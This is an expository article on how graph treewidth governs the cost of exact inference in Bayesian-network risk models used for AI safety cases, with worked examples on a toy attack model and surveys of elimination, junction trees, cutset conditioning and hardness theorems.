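# Tractable inference in structured risk models for AI safety cases

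## Safety cases, risk models and the probabilities asked of them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars for decades, and in the past few years AI developers and government researchers have begun to draft them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of these arguments rely on probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker succeeds or that a safeguard fails. These probabilities come from a risk model, which links hazards, intermediate events and harms and attaches probabilities to them. The computation needed to get a probability from a risk model varies enormously, even between models with the same number of variables. A laptop may solve one in under a second, while no known exact method is practical for another.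 The difference comes largely from which variables depend on which.

Most safety cases follow a pattern of claim, argument and evidence, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The writer states a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims, gives an argument for each and cites the evidence behind the argument. The writer also looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise one AI safety case for leaving out the argument. It rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence bears on the claim.

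Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that makes a credible argument for safety, and so may never explore most of the failure paths that a risk modeller tries to map. Touzet and colleagues therefore warn against using a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has argued that a persuasive safety case can hide many unexamined failures.

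A safety case can cite a risk model's output as evidence. If a developer claims to have identified, estimated and mitigated all the key hazards of a system, the model's scenarios and estimates can support the claim that the hazards were identified and estimated. Other claims may rest on test results, mathematical proofs about the software or compliance with a standard, so a safety case need not contain any probabilities. When it does, a reviewer may worry that the model represents the world poorly or, separately, that the analyst could not compute what the model implies and used a rougher figure.

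### Who uses them and who asks for them

Safety cases first formally appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Among AI organisations, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.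 A model at OpenAI must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to outside customers.

OpenAI's attention to training partly answers a complaint by Feakins and colleagues about the AI field generally. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. Safety cases for AI have mostly come at deployment, when the developer reports that it looked for problems and found none. In established safety engineering, engineers first identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and set an acceptable level of risk. They write the argument justifying what they did only after this risk assessment. On that view, a safety case without a risk assessment is "paper safety".

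The demand for risk models comes mainly from regulators. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers providers of the most advanced models, which its chairs assumed would be only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. They then compare the result with acceptance criteria they set in advance, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty.

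This demand is softer than it sounds. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that a provider may show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against such providers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission text also accepts a qualitative score, such as "moderate", instead of a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody has settled what the state of the art is. It finds the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which recommend risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

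Company practice reflects that latitude. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company models systemic risks and estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It expresses these estimates as tiers where it finds this practicable. For instance, a model reaches the second cyber tier when it substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling up their operations. Such a tier mainly describes what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues would call that an input to a risk model, because the output must be in units of likelihood and harm.

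They want the output as a number so that decision-makers can rank scenarios, see at which step AI adds most to the danger, and revise estimates when new test results or incidents arrive. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. A quantitative model is useful only if its answers can be computed, and an exactly computed answer is no more reliable than the judgments that went into it.

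### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and the branches include convincing synthetic media, a failure of human oversight to spot them, and recommendation algorithms that amplify them. An analyst can use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that bring about the top event. If the basic events are independent and each appears only once in the tree, the probabilities are easy to calculate. Two events with probabilities p and q give pq at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) at an OR gate.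 These formulas no longer hold when the events share a cause.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each point where a safety barrier may work or fail. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a developer releases a model capable of sophisticated phishing without sufficient safeguards. The first branch is whether someone adapts the model for attacks, the second is whether existing defences detect the new method, and the third is whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The tree has four endings, because a path stops if nobody adapts the model or if the defences detect the method. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each of these can depend on everything earlier in the path, so event trees handle dependence well, but a full tree with n yes-or-no questions has 2ⁿ paths. Analysts often use a fault tree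 to calculate the failure probability of each barrier in an event tree. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. Each variable carries a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values in one row for each combination of its parents' values. Touzet and colleagues suggest a network in which the risk of a cyberattack depends on the AI model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the vulnerability of the target. If each of those three parents has two values, the table for the attack has 2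 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of the world:

P(x₁, …, xₘ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₘ | parents of xₘ)

A network can take much less storage than a single table. A table over ten yes-or-no variables needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, while a network over the same variables needs at most 10 × 8 = 80 rows if no variable has more than three parents. Event trees fit into the same format, and so do fault trees, because a gate is a table of zeros and ones.

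That generality has drawbacks. The graph is itself a strong assumption, and Touzet and colleagues caution that it can be hard to validate. Jackson and colleagues add that Bayesian networks scale badly, because the tables need many numbers, which experts find difficult to supply, and because inference comes to require too much computation. Even a compact network that takes little memory to store may still be intractable for inference.

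### A small model of an attack

An invented example shows where the expense comes from. Let C stand for "the AI system gives strong general help to an attacker", with probability 0.1. An attack has n steps, S1 to Sn. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if C holds and 0.1 if it does not, and once the truth about C is settled the steps are independent of one another. The harm H occurs when all the steps succeed. In the graph, arrows run from C to every step and from every step to H. All the steps have the same small table:

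| Value of C | Probability that the step succeeds | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| C holds | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C does not hold | 0.1 | 0.9 |

C is a common cause, a variable that influences several others and so makes them dependent. On its own, each step succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Using 0.18^n would give the wrong probability for H, because one success makes the next more likely.

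People who consult a risk model mostly want one of three things from it. The most obvious is the probability of harm. With three steps it is

P(H) = 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0729 + 0.0009 = 0.0738

or a little over 7 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which C holds.

An investigator may instead want the probability of a cause given an observation, which is a value that the analyst has seen and fixed in the network. Suppose an incident report shows that S1 succeeded. The probability that S1 succeeds and C holds is 0.09, and the probability that S1 succeeds is 0.18, so the probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. If S2 also succeeded, the probability of C rises to 0.9. The report on S1 alone also raises the probability of harm, H, in the three-step model from 0.0738 to 0.41.

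The analyst can also find the effect of a safeguard by changing a table and computing P(H) again. Suppose a new filter halves the chance that S1 succeeds when C holds, from 0.9 to 0.45, and changes nothing else. The probability of harm falls from 0.0738 to about 0.0374. Installing a safeguard differs from making an observation, and confusing them gives wrong answers. If the analyst sees S1 fail, the probability of C drops to about 0.012, and the chance that S2 succeeds drops with it, from 0.18 to about 0.11. If a safeguard blocks S1 outright, S1's failure is not evidence about C, so S2 still succeeds with probability 0.18. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed a calculus for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, which Jackson and colleagues count among the field's main tools.

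All three queries require computing sums of products. The probability of a cause is one such sum divided by another, and the effect of a safeguard is the difference between two of them. Essentially all the computation needed to use the model therefore goes into these sums.

The naive way to compute the probability of H is to list every combination of values for C and the steps, multiply the table entries for each combination, and add up the products for the combinations in which H occurs. With C and three steps, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number.

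| Steps | Combinations of C and the steps | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.0738 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.0349 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 0.0122 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 0.0042 |
| 60 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002 |

A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 73 years for the sixty-step model, and adding one step would double that. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine twice as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time. Sixty steps is a reasonable number for a model that has to cover several kinds of attacker, target and safeguard. The size of the written model can also double with each added step. H has n parents, so its full table has 2ⁿ rows, and the probability of harm is zero in all but one of them.

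Yet the last column of the table took almost no work. H requires every step to succeed, and once C is fixed the steps are independent, so their probabilities simply multiply. The whole sum shrinks to two products:

P(H) = 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

For sixty steps, this takes 120 multiplications and one addition. The answer is exact, and the calculation includes the common cause instead of treating the steps as independent.

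The shortcut works because fixing C makes the steps independent of one another. That would no longer hold if the chance of each step also depended on the outcomes of all the earlier steps, and the table for the last step alone would then have 2ⁿ rows. Real risk models fall between these extremes, with some shared causes and some steps that affect one another directly. Whether any method can avoid doubling the work with each added step depends largely on the width of the graph, which is roughly the number of variables that a calculation has to handle together.

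## Why graph width sets the cost of exact inference

The shortcut for the sixty-step attack model worked by pulling common factors out of a sum. Computing ab + ac takes two multiplications and one addition, while the equivalent a(b + c) takes one of each. In a sum over billions of combinations, most terms share factors, so repeated factoring can remove nearly all the work. Variable elimination applies this factoring to any Bayesian network, and the amount of work it removes depends on the graph.

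### Eliminating one variable at a time

Zhang and Poole, in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, describe the method as a series of operations on a list of tables. At the start, the list holds the network's conditional probability tables. Eliminating a variable X takes three steps:

1. Take every table that mentions X off the list.
2. Multiply these tables together. The product is a table over X and all the variables that appeared alongside it.
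3. Add up the entries that differ only in the value of X. This "sums out" X and leaves a smaller table over the other variables, which goes back on the list.

The answer stays exact because tables that do not include X are constant in the sum over X and can be moved outside it. The analyst repeats the steps until only the variable of interest is left, multiplies the remaining tables, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there are observations, the analyst first deletes every table entry that contradicts them.

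Take the attack model with three steps, leaving the harm H aside for the moment. An incident report shows that S1 succeeded, and an investigator wants the probability that S2 succeeded too. The list holds the tables for C, S1, S2 and S3. Fixing S1 reduces its table to two numbers, 0.9 if C holds and 0.1 if it does not. Eliminating S3 means adding its chances of success and failure for each value of C. Both sums are 1, so S3 drops out without affecting anything. Eliminating C then gives

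S2 succeeds: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

S2 fails: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The two results add up to 0.18, the probability of the report. Dividing by 0.18 gives a probability of 0.5 that S2 succeeds, up from 0.18 before the report.

No table in this calculation covered more than two variables. The second step, the multiplication, can require a lot of computation because the product covers every variable that shares a table with X. Each of those variables multiplies the size of the product by the number of values it can take.

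### From the network to its width

An analyst can work out how large the tables will get without looking at any probabilities. The calculation uses the moral graph, which is made by linking all parents of each variable to one another and dropping the arrow directions. Parents need links because they all appear in their child's table. In the moral graph, the neighbours of a variable X are exactly the variables that share a table with it. Eliminating X deletes it from the graph and links its neighbours to one another, since they now share the new table. These added links are called fill-in edges.

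The elimination order is the order in which variables are summed out of the model. Any order gives the right answer, as *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2024) notes, but some orders can require far more computation than others. Suppose the attack model has 20 steps and no H, so that the graph is a star with C at the centre. Summing out the steps first keeps every product to four entries, because each step's only neighbour is C. If C is summed out first, the product covers C and all 20 steps, and these 21 yes-or-no variables give it 2,097,152 entries.

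The effect of elimination order is harder to spot by eye in less extreme cases. *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013) gives an example with six variables and only a few links. In one order, the new tables cover at most two variables, while in the reverse order they cover up to three.

Eliminating a variable creates a group made up of that variable and its neighbours at that moment. The width of an elimination order is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of the graph, or simply its width, is the smallest width that any order achieves. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) uses these definitions and points out that the elimination order determines how much computation the method needs for observations, for interventions such as installing a safeguard, and for questions about what would have happened otherwise. Subtracting one gives every tree a width of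 1. A rectangular grid has a width equal to its shorter side, so a long thin grid needs little computation compared with a large square one.

For a network of m variables with at most d values each, and an order of width w, the bound on computation follows from counting.

- Each elimination forms a product over at most w + 1 variables, which has at most d^(w+1) entries.
- The network starts with m tables and each elimination adds one, so there are never more than 2m tables in the whole run. Each of them enters only one product.
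- Filling in all the products therefore takes at most 2m × d^(w+1) multiplications, and summing out takes at most m × d^(w+1) additions.

The total is of order m × d^(w+1). The new tables together need memory of order m × d^w, because each covers at most w variables. The computer never has to store a whole product, since it can add each entry to the new table as soon as it has calculated it. The original tables also need memory, but none has more than d^(w+1) entries, because each covers a variable and its parents, which are all linked in the moral graph.

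The number of variables only multiplies the cost, while the width is in the exponent. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, conclude that the number of variables is not the limiting factor, and that analysts should check the width before they give up on exact answers. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables with width 5 needs products of at most 64 entries each, which a laptop handles easily, although the network has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The number of values matters too, because it is the base of the exponent:

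| Width | Largest product, two values each | Memory to store it at 8 bytes an entry | Largest product, five values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 512 bytes | 15,625 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 16 kilobytes | about 49 million |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 17 megabytes | about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 17 gigabytes | about 4.7 × 10²¹ |

If a modeller replaces two-state variables such as "the safeguard works or fails" with five-point scales throughout the network, an easy calculation can become infeasible even though the graph has no new arrows.

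### The width of the attack model

In the full attack model, H has all n steps as parents, so the moral graph links every step to every other. It also links both C and H to every step. The only pair without a link is C and H.

The width of this graph is n. If the analyst eliminates C first, C and its n neighbours form a group of n + 1. The remaining variables, H and the steps, are all linked to one another, so they form a second group of n + 1. No other order can do better, because C and the steps are n + 1 variables that are all linked, and whichever of them the analyst eliminates first has the other n as neighbours. Starting with a step is worse, because a step is linked to C, H and all the other steps.

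With 20 steps, the largest table has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries, the same as the number of combinations of C and the steps that the naive method would list. Variable elimination saves essentially no work here because a single table joins all the steps. Parent divorcing fixes this by replacing that table with a chain of small ones.

Without H, the graph is the star from C to the steps, and the width falls to 1 however many steps there are. Dropping C as well would make the model more complex, though a modeller might have good reason to want to, since nobody can observe "strong general help to an attacker" directly. The steps remain correlated without C, so summing it out links them all to one another and raises the width from 1 to n − 1. With 20 steps, the star needs 41 probabilities, one for C and two for each step. Describing the same behaviour without C takes a joint table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576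 entries.

Dropping C and treating the steps as independent would avoid that table, but for three steps it gives a probability of harm of about 0.006 instead of 0.0738. Modeling a common cause explicitly often takes the least computation of any accurate way to represent a dependence, and removing a variable can increase the computation needed to solve the model.

### Answering many questions at once

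Variable elimination computes the answer to one query per run. Someone reviewing a safety case may want the probability of every hazard in the model after a single incident report. A separate run for each hazard would repeat most of the work, and the junction tree algorithm avoids this repetition.

It relies on a second way of looking at width. A tree decomposition arranges the variables into overlapping groups and joins the groups into a tree, subject to three conditions:

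- Every variable belongs to at least one group.
- Any two variables with a link between them in the moral graph appear together in at least one group.
- If a variable belongs to two groups, it also belongs to every group on the path between them.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one. Peyrard and colleagues note that the smallest width of any decomposition equals the treewidth given by elimination orders, though proving this takes some effort. An elimination order is easy to convert into a decomposition because the groups it creates can serve as the groups of the tree. For the star with 20 steps, the groups are the pairs {C, S1}, {C, S2} through {C, S20}, joined in a row. For the full attack model, one group contains C and all the steps, and the other contains all the steps and H.

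A junction tree is a tree of this kind on which the computer calculates probabilities by passing small tables, called messages, between neighbouring groups. *A Comparison of Lauritzen-Spiegelhalter, Hugin, and Shenoy-Shafer Architectures for Computing Marginals* (2013) describes the procedure as two passes. The analyst first assigns each probability table to a group that contains all its variables and picks one group as the root. On the inward pass, the computer starts from the outermost groups. It multiplies the tables in each group, sums out the variables that the next group does not contain, and sends the result to that group. The third condition makes this valid, because a variable summed out at one group cannot appear again further along the path. When the messages reach the root, the computer has done the equivalent of one run of variable elimination. On the outward pass, it sends messages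 from the root back to the outermost groups.

Each group has then received information from the whole tree, so we can find the probability of any variable by summing out the other variables in any group that contains it. The star with 20 steps has 19 links between groups, so 38 messages of two numbers each are enough to give the probabilities of C and all 20 steps. According to Zhang and Poole, finding the probability of every variable takes twice as much computation as finding the probability of one.

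The shape of the tree depends only on the graph. If the analyst changes a probability, for example to model a better filter, or a new observation arrives, the same tree still works and only the messages need recalculating. But a fixed tree has to include every variable in the network, relevant or not. Zhang and Poole recommend junction trees when observations come in gradually and users want many probabilities. They recommend variable elimination for one-off questions, where the analyst can first discard parts of the network.

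### Leaving out what the question does not need

In the incident-report calculation, S3 disappeared because its probabilities of success and failure summed to 1. The same happens with any "barren" variable, meaning one that has no children, has not been observed and is not the subject of the question. Removing a barren variable may make its parents barren, so the analyst can keep removing variables until no barren ones remain. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) proves that this leaves the answer unchanged, and stresses that a variable is barren only relative to a particular question.

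An analyst can also remove variables that are independent of the subject given the observations. If the analyst already knows that C holds, learning about S1 doesn't change the probability of S2, so S1 can be removed. *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (2013) proves that removing both sorts of variable yields a network that is computationally equivalent for the question at hand.

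Pruning can reduce the network's width, which matters more than reducing its size. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) observes that the network left after pruning can be much less densely connected, and *Query DAGs* observes that pruning can turn a network with loops into one without any. In the attack model, if the investigator asks how the report on S1 changes the probability of C, H is barren, and removing it cuts the width from n to 1. If the investigator also knows that no harm occurred, H is observed and has to stay, so the width remains n. The amount of computation needed for exact inference can therefore differ greatly between questions about the same model.

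Observations can also reduce the work. Fixing a variable at its observed value removes it from every table that includes it, so it no longer links its neighbours. In Dechter's six-variable example, observing one well-placed variable and processing it first leaves tables over single variables, as if the graph were a tree. For this reason, she advises processing observed variables before any others.

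### Trading memory for time

An analyst can simplify inference by assuming each value of an unobserved variable in turn. Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes to the harm, H, each a separate chain of steps, and C affects the start of both. The graph then contains a loop. Fixing C removes the loop, because the two routes are then separate until they meet at H. The analyst can therefore solve the rest of the model once assuming that C holds and once assuming that it does not, then average the two results with weights 0.1 and 0.9.

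This technique is cutset conditioning, and the fixed variables are the cutset. If fixing them breaks every loop, each run needs only memory proportional to the size of the network. The technique requires one run for every combination of the cutset's values, or 2^c runs for c yes-or-no variables. Dechter (2013), in *Topological Parameters for time-space tradeoff*, shows that the width of a graph is never more than the size of its smallest cutset plus one, while the cutset can be far larger than the width. *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) concludes that elimination is never slower than conditioning, and that conditioning becomes useful when elimination runs out of memory.

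The analyst needs to fix only enough variables to bring the width down to what the computer can hold, even if some loops remain. *On finding minimal w-cutset* (2012) gives the memory requirement as that of the reduced width, and the running time as that of the reduced problem multiplied by the number of combinations of the fixed variables' values. Suppose a network of yes-or-no variables has width 30, and fixing ten well-chosen variables reduces it to 20. The largest product shrinks from about 2.1 billion entries to about 2.1 million, but the computer must process the reduced network 1,024 times. The total work stays about the same, while memory use falls to roughly a thousandth.

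The gain from ten variables is not always so large, and Dechter works through a more typical trade-off. In a network of eight variables with k values each, one scheme takes time proportional to k⁴ and memory proportional to k². Another needs only linear memory but takes time proportional to k⁵. With ten values per variable, the second scheme takes about ten times as long.

Fixing shared variables suits risk models in which a few broad causes, such as an AI system's capability or an attacker's resources, affect many otherwise separate events. Each run is also easy to interpret because it gives the risk under a particular assumption, for example that the system is highly capable, and a reviewer can inspect that figure separately.

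### Finding a good order

The amount of computation in all these cases depends on having a good elimination order, and finding the best one is also hard. Computing the width of an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, which means a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Bonnet (2024) proved in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* that even approximating the width within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard.

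Finding the best decomposition is hard in general, but it can still be feasible when the graph is narrow. Bonnet surveys an exact algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of variables when the width is fixed, although it grows extremely fast with the width. Another algorithm in the survey quickly finds a decomposition whose width is at most twice the smallest possible. That difference matters because the size of the largest product grows exponentially with the width. Using width 40 where 20 was possible raises the largest product from about 2 million entries to about 2.2 trillion.

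In practice, analysts use simple rules of thumb to choose an elimination order. The minimum-degree rule eliminates the variable with the fewest neighbours at that point. The minimum-fill rule eliminates the one that would add the fewest fill-in edges, and it finds an order with no fill-in edges if one exists. Peyrard and colleagues compared these rules and two others on 1,344 problems from genetics, computer vision and combinatorial optimisation. The average number of variables ranged from 183 to 917 across problem types. Minimum fill found narrower orders than the other simple rules, none of which took more than 0.37 seconds. A version that broke ties at random and tried again up to 30,000 times did slightly better, but took up to three minutes.

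A poor elimination order slows exact inference but doesn't change the answer. Any order gives only an upper limit on the width, so if a program reports 40, the true width may be lower. A modeller can get a lower limit from the graph. A variable and its parents are all linked to one another, so a variable with k parents forces a width of at least k. Both checks need only the arrows, so a team can run them on a draft of the model before asking experts for any probabilities, when the graph is still easy to redraw.

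### Models repeated over time

A developer may want to track a risk from month to month as safeguards wear out and attackers learn. The usual approach is to copy a small network for each period and add arrows from each copy to the next. The copies, called time slices, together form a dynamic Bayesian network.

To advance one month, the calculation needs only a joint probability table over the variables that connect past and future, not the full history. Boyen and Koller (2013) point out in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* that this table must include at least every variable that directly affects the next month. A variable with no influence beyond its own month can be summed out before the month ends.

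This table can rarely be split into smaller ones, even when the network is sparse. In a circle of four safeguards, for example, the state of each might depend on its own state the month before and on that of its left-hand neighbour. In the first month, all four are independent. In the second, neighbouring safeguards are dependent because they share an influence from the first month, but safeguards on opposite sides of the circle are still independent. By the third month, each safeguard depends on three of the four original states. Any two sets of three overlap, so every pair of safeguards is dependent. Boyen and Koller describe a similar sparse network in which all the variables are fully correlated by the third time slice, or by the second if a single observed variable is added. They find that, in general, the table splits only if the process consists of completely separate parts. They call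 this perhaps the most serious obstacle to using probabilistic reasoning on systems that change over time, and go on to develop an approximation.

The time for exact inference therefore grows linearly with the number of slices and exponentially with the number of connected variables in each. For N interlinked chains of variables with Q values each over T slices, *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (2013) gives a time proportional to T × N × Q^(N+2). With 52 weekly slices and yes-or-no variables, that is about 2.1 million operations for 10 chains and about 4.4 billion for 20. Modelling two years instead of one would only double either figure. Cutset conditioning does not help with long models of this kind. Two fully interlinked chains over 100 slices never need a group of more than four variables, but breaking all the loops means fixing 99 variables, one in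 nearly every slice.

Ordinary rules for choosing an elimination order also do badly on long models. *On Triangulating Dynamic Graphical Models* (Bilmes and Bartels, 2012) explains that such rules can easily start eliminating variables whose neighbours are spread over many slices, which creates very large groups. The standard remedy is to eliminate every variable in one slice before starting the next. The analyst can then work out a good order for one slice and its connections to the neighbouring slice, and reuse that order for a model of any length.

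The analyst has some choice over where one slice ends and the next begins, and Bilmes and Bartels show that a good choice can reduce computation. In one of their examples, four variables connect the slices as originally drawn, but only two do when the repeating pattern is cut at a different point. For yes-or-no variables, this shrinks the table carried forward from 16 entries to 4. Peyrard and colleagues consider eliminating a whole chain across all the slices before starting on the next chain. The size of the tables then depends on the number of slices, so this order can require less computation for a model with many chains and a short horizon.

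### A limit on the work from above

The bound of m × d^(w+1) is proven for any numbers in the tables. If an analyst finds an order of width 12 for a network of yes-or-no variables, no product will exceed 2¹³ = 8,192 entries, even if the probabilities later change. Adding an arrow to the graph may change the width, and therefore the bound.

The theorem does not rule out fast exact inference on a wide graph. The attack model with 60 steps has width 60, which is far too wide for plain variable elimination, but the two-product formula still gives its exact probability of harm because H's table is zero in all but one row. Width does not reflect those zeros because it depends only on which variables share a table, not on the numbers in the table.

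Zeros in the tables can reduce computation even where the answer has no simple formula. *Hypertree Decompositions Revisited for PGMs* (Arun, Jayarman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three variables, each with D values, and a table for each pair. A method that works through every combination takes time proportional to D³, as the width suggests. If each table has only N non-zero entries, a method that handles all three tables together and skips the zeros takes time proportional to N^1.5. With D = 1,000 and N = 10,000, that is about a million operations instead of a billion on the same graph.

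## Whether any method can escape the dependence on width

Variable elimination and junction trees take time exponential in the width, whatever the numbers in the tables, but a cleverer method might avoid this. The determinant of a matrix, for instance, is a sum of an enormous number of products, yet a standard shortcut computes it without listing them. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no such shortcut exists for inference on wide networks, but almost all of these reasons show only that a shortcut would contradict some other widely held belief. One of those beliefs, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026.

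### Inference as counting

Exact inference is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula made up of clauses. Each clause is an OR of a few yes-or-no variables or their negations, and a solution has to satisfy every clause. For example, five of the eight ways to set X1, X2 and X3 satisfy both "X1 or X2" and "X2 or X3": the four in which X2 is true, and the one in which X2 is false and X1 and X3 are true.

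Turning a formula into a Bayesian network takes three steps:

1. Each variable of the formula becomes a variable without parents that is true with probability 1/2.
2. Each clause becomes a yes-or-no variable whose parents are the variables in the clause. Its table of zeros and ones makes it true exactly when the clause holds.
3. A chain of AND variables joins the clauses. Each is true if its clause and the previous AND variable are both true.

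In the example, each of the eight settings has probability 1/8, so the last AND variable is true with probability 5/8. Multiplying by 8 gives the number of solutions, 5. For a formula with n variables, the multiplier is 2ⁿ. If no clause has more than three variables, no table has more than eight rows, and a formula with m clauses produces a network of at most n + 2m variables. A fast method for exact inference would therefore also count solutions quickly.

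Counting solutions is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, credit Gregory Cooper with the first proof, in 1990, that inference is NP-hard, and Dan Roth with a 1996 proof that a variant is #P-complete. Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

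### Two theorems about wide graphs

Cooper's proof shows that some networks are hard, but it does not show that all wide ones are. Some other property of the graph might make inference fast even when the width is large. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha looked for such a property in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2008). For each width k, they considered the easiest graph of that width with the hardest tables for that graph.

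Their theorem covers yes-or-no variables and any infinite sequence of graphs of growing width. It states that the time for inference with the hardest tables grows faster than every polynomial in k, even if a programmer writes a separate algorithm for each graph in the sequence. It needs two assumptions:

- NP-complete problems have no fast solution even when programmers may write a different program for each input length. This is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.
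- Every sufficiently wide graph contains a large grid, and the width required grows only polynomially with the side of the grid. "Contains" means that one can obtain the grid by deleting variables and links and by merging linked variables. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved this.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible when the graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it without crossing links. Each clause becomes a table with the entry 1 where the clause holds and a tiny number where it fails, so one can tell from the size of the total sum how many clauses can be satisfied at once. Deleting links and merging linked nodes turns any wide enough graph into a grid, and turns a grid that is not much larger than the planar graph into the planar graph. To make the wide graph behave like the planar one, the proof gives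 each deleted link a table of ones, which has no effect, and each merged pair a table that is 1 if the two variables agree and 0 if they do not. A fast method for the wide graphs would therefore solve the planar problem.

The theorem relates running time to width, not to network size. If the width w grows only as the logarithm of the number of variables m, then 2^w is about m, and variable elimination is fast even though the width has no upper limit. The theorem is stated for undirected models, in which each table belongs to a link between two variables and neither is the other's parent. A Bayesian network can imitate such a model by replacing each link with a yes-or-no variable that has the two linked variables as parents and is observed to be true. This extension to Bayesian networks is inferred here, not part of the theorem, but it is simple, and the resulting width is at most the original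 width or 2, whichever is larger.

In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved a sharper result about Bayesian networks directly. They asked for less than a probability: the algorithm only has to decide whether the probability of some value, given the observations, is above zero. Suppose an algorithm does this for arbitrary networks in time

f(G) × N^(o(w / log w))

where G is the moral graph, w its width, N the size of the network in bits and f any computable function. The "o" stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than w / log w. Then, according to the theorem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. ETH states that satisfiability for clauses of up to three variables, known as 3-SAT, takes time at least cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1.

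The proof begins with constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every listed pair of variables takes one of its permitted combinations. Each variable of the problem becomes a network variable with no parents and equally likely values. Each constraint becomes a yes-or-no child of the two variables it restricts. Kwisthout and colleagues work through an example with four variables, each with three possible values, and four constraints. Three of the 81 assignments satisfy every constraint, so the constraints all hold with probability 1/27, and the answer to the question is yes.

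The network still needs an AND to combine the constraints. A single AND variable with every constraint as a parent would link all the constraints to one another, just as the harm H links all the steps in the attack model. Even a balanced tree of small ANDs could raise the width too much. Kwisthout and colleagues instead give each group in a tree decomposition its own AND variable and chain these along the tree, which adds at most three to the width. This lets them apply a theorem Dániel Marx proved in 2007, which gives the same bound for constraint satisfaction under ETH.

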